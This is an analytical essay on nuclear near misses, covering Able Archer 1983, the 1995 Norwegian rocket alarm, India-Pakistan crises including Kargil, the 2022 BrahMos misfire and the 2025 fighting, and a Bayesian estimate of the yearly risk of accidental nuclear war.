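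Several Soviet actions in early November look alarming when set beside the exercise. Most of the dates below come from Lewis and colleagues.

| November 1983 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, reportedly moves to a wartime bunker |
| 4 to 10 | Soviet air forces suspend combat flights |
| 5 | Moscow tells KGB officers in London to look out for military alerts |
| 7 | Able Archer begins |
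| 8 to 9 | Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe raise their alert level; Moscow wrongly tells the KGB in London that American bases have gone on alert |
| 11 | Able Archer ends |

Gordon Barrass, a British intelligence veteran, had dated the start of Able Archer to November 2. In a letter reprinted in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), Nate Jones of the National Security Archive corrected this to a later date, citing an American Air Force report written at the time. The bunker move and the flight suspension therefore began before the exercise and could not have been reactions to anything that happened during it. Soviet commanders may have been anticipating Able Archer or reacting to the manoeuvres that preceded it.

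Leonard Perroots, an Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, was the American officer who saw the Soviet preparations most closely. According to the *Claremont Review*, Soviet squadrons as far west as East Germany were readying their aircraft. Perroots advised his commander not to raise the American alert level, and the commander agreed. If they had raised it, Moscow's false report about American bases would have become true, and each side would have had real evidence that the other was preparing for war.

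### Was there a war scare?

American intelligence agencies at first concluded that there had been no scare. In December 1983, CIA analysts wrote that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'", according to the National Security Archive. In May 1984, the agencies jointly estimated that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the estimate, thought the leaders were "just rattling their pots and pans". Perroots disagreed in a memorandum he wrote as he retired in January 1989.

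His complaint led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, to review the case. It read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews, all with American and British officials. In February 1990, the board concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It believed that important Soviet leaders had truly feared a surprise attack and that RYaN had made this fear worse. Worried leaders demanded more reports of suspicious activity, which worried them further. The board was more cautious about the exercise itself, writing that Soviet commanders "may have been seriously concerned" that it was cover for an attack, but that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge.

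Miles, a Cold War historian who worked from the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies, argues that no such scare took place, for three main reasons. First, nearly all the evidence that Moscow feared Able Archer goes back to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, and the documents he smuggled out do not link RYaN to the exercise. Second, RYaN was nowhere near ready. Kryuchkov told the East Germans a month before the exercise that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken", and RYaN's designers did not settle on a final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, thought RYaN was a waste of time. Third, Soviet memoirs that discuss the dangers of 1983 at length leave out Able Archer, and Kryuchkov considered the shooting down of the airliner the most dangerous episode of the decade.

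Miles is persuasive about the top Soviet leaders. Neither the board nor anyone since has produced a Soviet document in which leaders considered striking first, and American beliefs about Soviet fear are poor evidence of that fear. General Andrian Danilevich, who worked at General Staff headquarters, said that nobody there had expected an attack. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, told the East Germans in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war".

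The evidence is weaker further down the chain of command. The KGB's archives remain closed, and Miles calls the East European files an imperfect substitute. Some scholars suspect that Soviet intelligence officers withheld alarming details from their leaders. If so, the absence of a war scare from the memoirs would show that the leaders were calm, but not that their forces were. The 1990 report described broad measures. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* lists a rise in alert levels across Soviet forces that ended when the exercise did.

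Documents released since have not settled the matter. The National Security Archive obtained the board's report in 2015, after a 12-year effort, and declared the scare real. It sued in 2019 for Perroots's memorandum, which is now also public, according to Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. The memorandum is valuable because Perroots saw the intelligence as it came in, but he could see only what Soviet units were doing and had to guess why. Miles (2021) still holds the view he set out in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*. Most likely, some Soviet commanders took precautions against an attack that their leaders did not expect. Such precautions were dangerous because they can provoke a response, but they were far from a decision to go to war.

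### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya, on Norway's northern coast, to study the northern lights. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres. More than 600 rockets had gone up from the site before, but none as big. On Russian radar, it looked much like a Trident missile launched from an American submarine.

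Norway had given notice of the launch five weeks earlier, in a letter that Podvig later published on his blog, Russian strategic nuclear forces (2005). The letter went to the foreign embassies in Oslo, which were to inform their governments, and it named the rocket and the areas where each stage would fall. It said that no reply was necessary, so the Norwegians could not tell whether anyone in Moscow had read it. One explanation for the alarm is that Russian officials lost the letter. Podvig thinks they may equally have filed it without noticing that this rocket was larger than the others, in which case the radar crews would have been expecting something small.

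General Mikhail Kolesnikov, chief of the Russian General Staff, complained afterwards that Norway had given no precise time for the launch. Lewis and colleagues reject this because the letter contained a schedule, but Kolesnikov was right that it gave no exact time. The launch could take place on any day between January 15 and February 10, from five in the morning until noon, depending on scientific conditions. A crew that had read the notice would still have had to watch for the rocket on 27 mornings in a row.

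Russian planners had considered that an attack might begin with a single missile, because a warhead exploding at high altitude could blind their radars just before the main attack. The crews reported a missile, and according to Lewis and colleagues, President Boris Yeltsin learned of it within minutes. He and Kolesnikov each had a briefcase for authorizing a nuclear launch, and they followed the rocket's path by telephone until it was clear the rocket would land outside Russia.

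The next day, Yeltsin announced that he had used his briefcase for the first time. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the episode "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control expert, wrote in 2013 that Yeltsin's generals had probably told him to launch. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares these claims with Russian accounts, most of which are much less alarming. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, agrees that the alarm reached the briefcase but writes that it reportedly never reached the crews who would have launched the missiles. An officer at a warning station told the newspaper *Izvestia* that the rocket was clearly heading for Spitsbergen.

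Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day. He believes it probably stopped at the command centre of the early-warning army, and he finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later. They had reasons to do so. The war in Chechnya was making the army look weak, and the newspaper *Kommersant* suggested at the time that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons. The forces that ran the warning system were also resisting a takeover by another service and stood to gain from looking important.

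The staging remains a theory, and Russian officers who deny any danger have reputations to protect. But Podvig's wider argument does not depend on the staging. Russia had no plan to launch in response to one missile, and its standard procedure was still to wait for explosions on its territory. Its satellites were at nearly full strength in January 1995 and would have shown no launches from the American missile fields. Podvig rated the danger at about three out of ten. Unlike in 1983, the equipment worked properly and relations with the United States were fairly calm; the failure was that a letter was not passed on.

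### Slow procedures and poor sensors

The Soviet Union could put dozens of warning satellites into orbit, but it declared the system, called Oko, ready before it was. The military first accepted Oko for limited service in 1978, when it seldom had more than two working satellites. Podvig's analysis of their orbits shows that until 1981 the satellites could not observe the operational American missile bases and were probably monitoring test launches from California. In 1979 the Soviet Union ordered a better design that could detect a missile against the Earth's surface, but it did not reach orbit until 1991.

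Fear of nuclear destruction made states careful in some ways, as Waltz expected, but fear of a surprise attack also led Soviet officials to start collecting reports for RYaN years before they had agreed on what the reports meant. This problem gets worse in tense years, because officials want warnings sooner and believe them more readily.

The Soviet Union was protected from its poor sensors in 1983 largely by the slowness of its plans. Commanders who intend to wait for explosions before responding have time to discover that sunlight caused a satellite's missile warning. Leveson recommends this kind of loose coupling, but the Soviet military owed it partly to geography and technical weakness, and was trying to become faster. The shooting down of the Korean airliner shows what could happen without that time. The intercepting pilot could not identify the plane clearly in the dark, had orders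 to fire, and shot it down before anyone had established what it was.

A fire at Serpukhov-15 in May 2001 cut off all four of Russia's working early-warning satellites, and only one later returned to service. Podvig argued in 2002 that this was very unlikely to increase the risk of a mistaken launch, because commanders had never depended heavily on the satellites. The newer generation of satellites has also declined, and a December 2025 entry in Russian strategic nuclear forces' *Blog archive* describes it as "not in good shape". Podvig's conclusion still holds only if commanders today are as willing to wait as their Soviet predecessors were.

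## India and Pakistan: do new nuclear states behave as the old ones did?

The United States and the Soviet Union were far apart and never fought each other openly. India and Pakistan share a border and had fought three wars by the end of 1971. Both claim Kashmir, and a ceasefire line called the Line of Control divides it between them. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Pakistan could probably have dropped a bomb from an aircraft by the mid-1980s, and both tested nuclear weapons openly in May 1998. Proliferation pessimists have long thought that deterrence was most likely to fail here, so optimists count each crisis that ends without a nuclear explosion as strong evidence for their side.

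The crises between India and Pakistan at first seemed to support the optimists. *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (Knopf, 2002) describes political scientist Devin Hagerty's study of the crises of 1986–87 and 1990, when Pakistan was still building its arsenal. Pessimists thought a rival would be most tempted to attack at this stage, but India did not attack. Hagerty wrote in a 1998 book that international relations theory had no more "ironclad law" than that nuclear states do not fight wars with one another, but India and Pakistan were fighting within a year.

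### Kargil, 1999

In the spring of 1999, Pakistani soldiers and guerrillas occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control, near the town of Kargil. Pakistan's government claimed the intruders were Kashmiri insurgents. After its first attempts to dislodge them failed, India began a combined air and ground campaign on May 26. By early July Pakistan was close to defeat. Its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington, where President Bill Clinton demanded an unconditional withdrawal, and on July 12 Sharif called for the troops to leave. According to Knopf, most accounts put the deaths at 1,000 or more, the usual threshold for calling a conflict a war.

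Waltz argued that fear of nuclear retaliation makes rulers careful. In the 2003 edition of his book with Sagan, he acknowledged that nuclear states may fight limited wars but held that the risk of nuclear war keeps them limited. India's conduct fits this well. Its army invaded Pakistan with little hesitation in 1965 and 1971, but in 1999 the government barred its aircraft from crossing the Line of Control, even though the ban protected Pakistan's supply lines and cost Indian lives. When the army chief, Ved Prakash Malik, said that a second front might become necessary, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee replied, "but General Sahib, they have a nuclear bomb!" Pakistan also kept its reserves and its air force out of the battle.

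Sagan was more interested in how the war began. Several scholars believe that Pakistani planners expected fear of escalation to slow India's response. This is an example of the *stability-instability paradox*, in which confidence that nuclear weapons will prevent a big war can make a small one look safe. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described it in 1961. Sagan also saw organizational failure. Army officers had planned the incursion, and how much they told Sharif is still disputed. Bruce Riedel, an adviser to Clinton, later wrote that American intelligence had seen Pakistan's army preparing nuclear missiles, and that Sharif seemed surprised when Clinton mentioned it.

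It is uncertain how far either country readied its nuclear weapons during the war. Pervez Musharraf, who was Pakistan's army chief at the time, wrote in his memoirs that the country's nuclear capability was not yet operational in 1999. Indian accounts describe Pakistani missile preparations and say that India dispersed some of its own missiles and moved warheads close to them. Each government had reasons to exaggerate or deny such steps.

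Waltz gives the better explanation of why the Kargil war stayed small, but his theory does not easily explain why Pakistan started it. Pakistan's planners presumably did not want a nuclear war, but they risked one. India's restraint is also less impressive because India was winning without crossing the Line of Control. Its national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, said that leaders had been "95 percent sure" the army would not have to cross. Nobody knows what they would have done if the counterattack had failed.

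Pakistan held no official inquiry afterwards, largely because Sharif's government feared the army's reaction, according to the Pakistani scholar Hasan-Askari Rizvi. Musharraf overthrew Sharif that October.

### Small arsenals kept in pieces

Sagan's evidence about accidents came mainly from the American military, which kept thousands of weapons ready for use. Jordan Seng, another political scientist, objected in a 1997 article, "Less Is More", that a new nuclear state does not need such a force. It can hide a few weapons, so it has less need to fire them quickly. The few people who handle them can answer directly to national leaders, without the layers of command a large force requires. A small, simple force also has fewer parts that could interact in unplanned ways, the danger that normal accident theory describes.

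Karl (2001), in *Lessons for Proliferation Scholarship in South Asia*, found support for this view in what India and Pakistan did after their 1998 tests. In January 2001, the US Defense Department reported that India probably stored its weapons as components and would need a few days to a week to assemble and deploy a few of them. Pakistan probably did the same. A bomber carrying no assembled bomb cannot cause an accident like the one at Goldsboro. Neither country had an advanced warning system, but this did not trouble optimists, because a state without such a system cannot fire its missiles in response to the system's false alarms. This argument is better than it may first appear, because there were false warnings at both NORAD and Serpukhov-15.

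Karl also noted that pessimists would have expected Pakistan, the weaker country, to go openly nuclear first, but India did. Vajpayee decided on the tests as soon as he took office, without consulting the military or senior members of his cabinet. The decision was hardly careful, but it did not come from the military pressure that pessimists had warned about. Karl provisionally concluded that the record fitted the optimists' view far better.

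Peter Feaver has a good answer, which is that his always/never dilemma applies to small arsenals too. Weapons kept in pieces deter an enemy only if someone can assemble them in time, so leaders must decide when to assemble them and hand them to the military. If they do so early in a crisis, they give up their safest arrangement just as the danger rises, and the enemy may think they are preparing to attack. Officers also gain influence over decisions when leaders most need to coordinate military moves with diplomacy, and everyone has poor information. A small arsenal is also easier to destroy, which gives its owner a reason to prepare to use it early.

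The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* reduces the choice to when a state removes its *negative controls*, the locks and rules that prevent unauthorized use. The United States faced the same question in October 1962, when its alert procedures put nuclear missiles on the fighters that went to meet Maultsby's U-2.

Newer deployments fit Seng's picture less well. India had between 25 and 40 warheads in 2000 and about 150 two decades later. It now keeps some weapons fully assembled and at higher readiness, and in 2016 it put a nuclear-armed submarine, the *Arihant*, into service. To retaliate from the sea, a submarine must carry its warheads rather than leave them in storage on land. Pakistan has developed short-range nuclear missiles for use against an advancing army, including the Nasr, which has a range of about 60 kilometres. Such missiles must be near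 the front to be useful, and their crews might lose contact with headquarters once fighting starts. Pakistan has moved toward letting commanders prepare and use weapons quickly, possibly without a political order.

Neither country has copied the Cold War arsenals, and many of their warheads are probably still stored apart from their missiles. But both countries have been moving away from the features that reassured Karl, which came partly from poverty and an early stage of development.

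New nuclear states could learn from the mistakes of the old ones, as Waltz expected, but secrecy made this harder in Pakistan. Naeem Salik, a retired Pakistani brigadier, writes that secrecy discouraged discussion of command and safety even inside the government, so nuclear doctrine lagged far behind the weapons. The United States decided that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it to give Pakistan permissive action links, the coded locks it uses on its own weapons.

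### The BrahMos launch of March 2022

On the evening of March 9, 2022, an Indian Air Force crew accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India uses with conventional warheads. Pakistan's military said that its air defence centre detected the missile over India at 6:43 p.m. and watched it turn toward Pakistan. The missile crossed airspace that airliners were using and came down at 6:50 near Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It had no live warhead, according to Pakistan, and damaged some property but hurt nobody.

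India did not immediately tell Pakistan what had happened, although the two armies have a hotline. Pakistan announced the intrusion at a press conference the next day, and India's defence ministry acknowledged the launch only on March 11. The two countries had agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests and of accidents with nuclear weapons, but neither agreement clearly covered a conventional cruise missile fired by mistake. India did not need a treaty to call Pakistan, though, so its silence is still hard to excuse.

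Pakistan responded with restraint. It did not shoot at the missile or retaliate, and it asked for a joint investigation, which India refused. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because the first assessment suggested something was wrong. Pakistan has not confirmed this. The circumstances favoured caution, because there was only one missile, it hit nothing important, and a ceasefire along the Line of Control had mostly held for a year. If the missile had arrived during a week of real missile strikes, Pakistani officers would have had little reason to suspect an accident.

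India's explanation changed. The defence ministry first blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August 2022, the air force said that three officers had departed from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them. Pakistan called this inadequate and repeated its request for a joint inquiry. The air force later told a court in Delhi that the crew had known the live missiles' connectors were still plugged into the launcher's junction box but had failed to stop the launch. One of the officers, challenging his dismissal, argued that he had been trained for maintenance, not operations.

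Sagan's account of the politics of blame fits these events closely. The three officers may have deserved punishment, but their dismissal does not explain why a maintenance exercise could launch a live missile or why nobody called Pakistan. India never published its inquiry, so outsiders cannot tell whether it fixed either problem. The accident is evidence of what can happen with missiles kept ready on their launchers, and both countries now want some of their nuclear missiles closer to that state. It does not directly contradict Seng, who was writing about nuclear weapons stored in pieces.

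### From Kargil to the fighting of May 2025

Indian leaders have become more willing to attack Pakistan since 1999.

| Crisis | Trigger | India's military response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Pakistani troops seize positions near Kargil | Air and ground attacks on its own side of the Line of Control |
| 2001–02 | Attack on India's parliament | A huge mobilization, but no invasion |
| 2008 | Attack on Mumbai | None, partly for fear of nuclear escalation |
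| 2016 | Attack on Indian soldiers in Kashmir | A short raid across the Line of Control |
| 2019 | Suicide bombing of Indian police in Kashmir | An air strike at Balakot, beyond Kashmir |
| 2025 | Gunmen kill 26 people near Pahalgam in Kashmir | Strikes in several parts of Pakistan, including on air bases |

The 2019 crisis also showed how badly organizations can perform under pressure. While Indian and Pakistani aircraft were fighting on February 27, an Indian air defence crew shot down an Indian helicopter near Srinagar, killing the six airmen on board and a civilian on the ground. Prime Minister Narendra Modi nevertheless boasted a few weeks later that the air force had called Pakistan's nuclear bluff.

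On May 7, 2025, two weeks after the killings near Pahalgam, India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir that it described as terrorist camps. It blamed Pakistan for the killings, but Pakistan denied involvement. India called its strikes measured and said it had avoided military targets. Pakistan claimed to have shot down several Indian fighters that night, and India's top military officer later admitted that India had lost aircraft but did not say how many. Both sides then used drones and missiles against each other on a larger scale than ever before. On May 10, India struck several air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan attacked Indian bases the same day, and by evening the two governments had agreed to a ceasefire, which President Donald Trump announced.

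The record on nuclear signalling is thin and contradictory. On the morning of May 10, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear weapons. Later that day, the defence minister said no such meeting had taken place or was planned. The announcement may have been a warning to India or to Washington, or the result of confusion. At the end of May, General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, chairman of Pakistan's joint chiefs, told Reuters that neither side had moved toward using nuclear weapons, but that miscalculation was always possible in a crisis. Indian officials also said the fighting had stayed conventional, but Trump said he had prevented a nuclear war. No public evidence shows that either country assembled or moved warheads. Outsiders do not know whether India chose Nur Khan because of what was near it, or how Pakistan's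 commanders understood the strike.

The fighting lasted only four days and both governments stopped well short of an invasion. Fear of nuclear war probably contributed to this restraint. But Indian leaders seem to have concluded from each crisis that they can safely go further in the next one. They are relying on a handful of cases, which looks like normalization of deviance. Pakistan reasoned similarly when it kept supporting insurgents in Kashmir, believing that its nuclear weapons would hold India back.

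### Statistical studies of new nuclear states

Two countries are a small sample, so other researchers have compared all nuclear states. In 2009, the political scientist Michael Horowitz studied whether experience with nuclear weapons affects how states behave in militarized disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of force between states. He measured how often the target of a challenge responded with a military move of its own, and included in his statistical models the time since each state had acquired the bomb. New nuclear states were significantly more likely to respond to challenges this way and to have their own challenges met with a military response, but both effects reversed with time.

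This supports the pessimists about the early years and the optimists about later ones. But few states have had nuclear weapons, and most of the experienced ones gained that experience in the same decades. The United States and the Soviet Union had also settled some of their worst disputes over Europe by the time they were experienced, so those settlements, rather than learning, may have calmed them. India and Pakistan have not settled their dispute over Kashmir, and after more than 25 years as declared nuclear powers they fought on a wider front in 2025 than in 1999.

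*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) found that two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to go to war than other pairs of states, and were neither more nor less prone to smaller clashes. Earlier work had implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, but Bell and Miller used methods they considered more suitable.

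The contrast arises because an ordinary regression can push a group's estimated risk almost to zero if the group has no wars in the data, and a single war can then change that estimate substantially. Suppose, for illustration, that similar pairs without nuclear weapons would have fought two wars in the same period and that the nuclear pairs fought one. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 40 per cent of the time. The finding therefore means that the data contain too few nuclear pairs and too few wars to establish whether nuclear weapons prevent wars.

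Bell and Miller also found more low-level conflict, though not more war, in pairs where only one state had the bomb. They think this happens because nuclear states expand their interests, not because the weapons shield them while they provoke stronger neighbours. If they are right, Pakistan's behaviour at Kargil is unusual. But *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, a reanalysis of the same evidence, attributes much of the increase in low-level conflict to including every possible pair of states, most of which have little to fight about, and pooling them as if they were alike. The increase was less robust when the reanalysis handled differences between pairs in other ways.

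The period before a state has the bomb may be more dangerous than the years just after. A cross-national study published by the Rising Powers Initiative found that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to acquiring nuclear weapons, especially in territorial disputes. Once the state has them, the risk drops sharply, but not below the risk for states that never sought them. This complicates the optimists' case, because a government that seeks the bomb for safety may first increase its risk of being attacked.

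*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a model in which conventional war is much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. A safer nuclear balance therefore leaves more room for conventional war, as the stability-instability paradox holds. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan 2026) argues that earlier studies of the paradox gave mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict, such as fighting through proxies. It adds a measure of such conflict and finds that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to fight this way. This matches Pakistan's support for insurgents in Kashmir, and it suggests that some of the violence optimists credit nuclear weapons with preventing took an indirect form instead.

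### What would settle the argument

Knopf accepted in 2002 that the optimists did better by the usual tests of social science, because no crisis had ended in nuclear war. But he objected to treating the debate as a contest between theories, since Waltz's theory predicts what states usually do and organization theory can explain the exceptions, so both may be right. Knopf quoted Feaver's remark that a deterrence theory that predicted peace 99.5 per cent of the time would belong in the "social science hall of fame", though a government would still have to worry about the other 0.5 per cent.

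A government deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons has to weigh a lower risk of conventional war against a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose the weapons cut the yearly risk of a major conventional war by five percentage points, and a nuclear war would do 500 times as much harm. The weapons then make the country safer only if they add less than one chance in ten thousand of nuclear war each year. Knopf would also count the money a weapons programme takes and the pollution, health damage and political strain it causes, which both camps had largely ignored.

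Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, criticizes the optimists using deterrence theory, which they also rely on. A threat to start a war that would destroy both sides is hard to believe. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed that a state can instead make "threats that leave something to chance", by taking steps in a crisis that raise the risk of losing control until one side gives way. Rational leaders may therefore deliberately risk nuclear war. This is a serious problem for Waltz, who expected the destructiveness of such a war to make leaders avoid risks, because that destructiveness also makes risk-taking useful as a threat. Taking these risks also gives organizational failures more chances to lead to war, since leaders are counting on their forces to do only what they intend.

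Few scholars now defend optimism as boldly as Hagerty did before Kargil. Arms Control Wonk's *Proliferation Optimism vs. Pessimism, Revisited* concludes that neither side has won. The rush of new nuclear states that pessimists feared has not happened, but many countries, including oil-rich states in the Middle East, have begun programmes to build nuclear power plants, which the essay counts against the optimists. It also argues that the old debate gave too little weight to American alliances and diplomacy, which had kept several countries from seeking weapons. American intervention was important in South Asia as well. Pakistan withdrew from Kargil after Clinton demanded it, and American officials telephoned both capitals before the ceasefire of May 2025. Waltz's theory does not explain what would happen in a crisis if no outside power stepped in.

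## How much the nuclear close calls can prove

No close call since 1945, including the crises between India and Pakistan, has ended in a nuclear explosion. Seventy years into the nuclear age, Rowan wrote in *A Perfect Record* that no warhead had ever exploded by accident or been launched without authorization, and that record has now lasted 81 years. Optimists credit the safeguards, while pessimists suspect luck. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues observe in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Sagan's collection of American near misses fits both views. The explanation matters for predicting the future because sound safeguards will probably work again, while luck may not last.

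### Two counts of the same history

Lewis and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, a British research institute, counted 13 cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used between 1962 and 2002. They included a case if someone had contemplated using nuclear weapons and had nearly done so through misjudgement or misperception. This rule excludes accidents like the one at Goldsboro, and also the Berlin crisis of 1961, in which Lewis and colleagues thought the two sides were hedging deliberately, not misreading each other. Four of the 13 cases come from the Cuban crisis. The rest include the NORAD alarms, Petrov's alarm, Kargil, and less famous events such as the failed Soviet coup of August 1991, which disrupted the chain of command. They concluded that the world had been lucky, and that individuals had several times "saved the day", often in breach of protocol.

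The French analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, came to the opposite conclusion. He examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and rated how near each had come to disaster, from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been responsible, prudent and careful. The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is nearly as sceptical, and suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

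Different methods of selecting cases explain part of the disagreement. Lewis and colleagues chose cases because they looked like close calls, so their list can't be used to estimate what share of all alarms end harmlessly. Tertrais included many events that were never very dangerous, and a large number of harmless events provides little evidence about the worst two or three.

Although their conclusions differ, both studies give people much of the credit for the close calls ending safely. Tertrais thinks those in charge are normally prudent. Lewis and colleagues agree that human judgement has so far favoured caution, but they question how long that can last, since caution has often meant breaking the rules. They and Tertrais disagree mainly about whether anyone should count on the same caution in future.

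In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018), Baum, de Neufville and Barrett compiled a longer list of 60 incidents. They did not rate how close each came to nuclear war, because experts disagree, and they cited Lewis and Tertrais as an example.

### Luck, judgement and design

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po and one of the Chatham House authors, tries to define nuclear luck more exactly in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020). By his definition, the world is lucky when people's efforts at control do not explain why an unwanted nuclear explosion didn't happen. Either something unconnected with the safeguards prevented it, or a safeguard failed and the failure helped. An example of the first kind is that the MiGs chasing Maultsby's U-2 ran short of fuel, which nobody had planned as a way to protect him. An example of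 the second is that Gervase Cowell made the world safer by not passing on Penkovsky's signal when he was supposed to.

A crisis that ended well through good management gives more reason to expect the next one to end well than a crisis that ended well through luck. A second sensor that exposes a false alarm will probably expose a similar one next year, but nobody can expect a blocked stairway to delay an angry captain on the next submarine. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that people who overlook this difference become overconfident about controlling nuclear crises, and that France shows some of the causes especially clearly. Robert McNamara was among the officials who came to the same view. He long denied that luck had mattered in the Cuban crisis but changed his mind later in life, according to Kalanyos (2025), in *What Luck Has to Do With It*.

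One person's judgement is harder to classify as luck or as an organization's achievement. If an organization selects and trains officers to doubt a warning of only five missiles, their doubt is partly its achievement. Petrov credited luck in his own case: "They were lucky it was me on shift that night." Weiner, who quotes him in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, adds that another officer would probably have started a nuclear war by reporting the attack as real. That claim goes too far, since there were three levels of command above Petrov and Soviet plans called for waiting.

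The table sorts the main close calls by what seems to have mattered most.

| Close call | What mainly stopped it | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, Bomb 1, 1961 | Designed check: the arm/safe switch | No stray current reached the switch |
| Duluth alarm, 1962 | Designed check: a recall before take-off | In Sagan's version, an officer flashing his lights |
| Maultsby's U-2, 1962 | Chance: the MiGs' fuel and his long glide | He ignored false radio instructions |
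| Submarine B-59, 1962 | Judgement: Savitsky's or Arkhipov's | In Ketov's account, a blocked stairway |
| Moorestown radar warning, 1962 | Judgement: officers waited for the impact | The warning showed only one missile |
| Penkovsky's signal, 1962 | Judgement: Cowell's | American officials checked further |
| Thule crash, 1968 | Chance: the bomber missed the radar | The captain had reported a fire |
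| NORAD test data, 1979 | Designed check: direct sensor data | Officers compared the two quickly |
| NORAD chip, 1980 | Designed check: direct sensor data | The numbers made no sense |
| Serpukhov-15, 1983 | Judgement: Petrov's | Higher commands and radars stood behind him |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Judgement: Perroots advised against an alert | Soviet leaders probably expected no attack |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Designed check: radar tracking | Relations were fairly calm |
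| Minot warheads, 2007 | Chance: no theft or crash for a day and a half | A ground crew noticed the missiles |
| BrahMos launch, 2022 | Judgement: Pakistani officers held their fire | The missile hit nothing important |

That makes five designed checks, six cases of judgement and three of chance, but several entries are disputable. The Goldsboro bomb could count as chance, and Duluth as judgement if Sagan's version is right. Petrov's case would count as a designed check if, as Podvig believes, someone higher up would certainly have caught the error. Depending on these choices, designed checks stopped between three and six of the 14. Thule also involved two dangers. Chance kept the bomber away from the radar, but according to the fact sheet *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, at least some of the safety systems worked in the bomber accidents and prevented a nuclear explosion.

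The timing of the close calls is more informative than the totals. Four of the five cases from 1962 ended through judgement or chance, while designed checks ended both NORAD alarms, which came on days when nobody expected an attack. The sample is small and hand-picked, but the pattern fits what Sagan and Feaver said about alerts.

### What 81 quiet years and 13 close calls imply

Suppose the chance of an accidental nuclear war is the same every year, and call it *r*. The chance of getting through 81 years without one is then (1 − *r*)⁸¹. If *r* were above about 3.6 per cent, that chance would be below 5 per cent, so statisticians would call 3.6 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on *r*.

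That bound rules out very little. A risk of 1 per cent a year would produce 81 years without an accidental nuclear war 44 per cent of the time, and a risk of 0.1 per cent would do so 92 per cent of the time. That record is therefore only about twice as likely under the smaller risk as under the larger. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1 per cent by the same standard would take about 300 such years. The yearly risk was also surely higher in 1962 than in 1995, so the bound is best read as a rough limit on the average.

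Close calls appear to offer more information, because they show how often the danger arises. The yearly risk of nuclear war is the number of close calls per year multiplied by the chance that one of them ends in war. There have been 13 in 81 years, or about one every six years. The chance that one ends in war is harder to estimate, because none has so far. Dividing zero by 13 gives zero, which would mean that a close call could never lead to war.

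Bayesian statistics deals with this by starting from a *prior*, which is how plausible each possible value seemed before the evidence. Under a uniform prior, every chance of disaster from 0 to 100 per cent is equally plausible. After *n* close calls without a disaster, the average chance of disaster in the next one is then 1/(*n* + 2). For 13 close calls this is 1/15, and multiplying by 13/81, the number of close calls per year, gives a yearly risk of about 1.1 per cent.

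But using a uniform prior means assuming, before counting the escapes, that the average close call has an even chance of ending in nuclear war, which few people believe. Another analyst might start with a Beta(1, 99) prior, whose average is 1 in 100. The same 13 escapes lower that average to 1 in 113, giving a yearly risk of about 0.14 per cent. Over an 80-year life, the chance of an accidental nuclear war is nearly 60 per cent with the uniform prior and about 11 per cent with Beta(1, 99).

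| Average chance of disaster per close call, before any evidence | After 13 escapes | Yearly risk with 13 close calls | Yearly risk with 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (uniform prior) | 1 in 15 | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100 (Beta(1, 99)) | 1 in 113 | 0.14% | 0.46% |
| 1 in 10,000 (Beta(1, 9999)) | 1 in 10,013 | 0.0016% | 0.0074% |

The evidence counts against the uniform prior. Someone who held it would have expected 13 escapes in a row only one time in 14, while someone who started from Beta(1, 99) would have expected them 88 per cent of the time. But the evidence barely distinguishes Beta(1, 99) from the most optimistic prior in the table, which makes 13 escapes almost certain and leads to a yearly risk about ninety times lower. Choosing between those two requires something other than the count, such as knowledge of launch procedures or of how officers behave under pressure.

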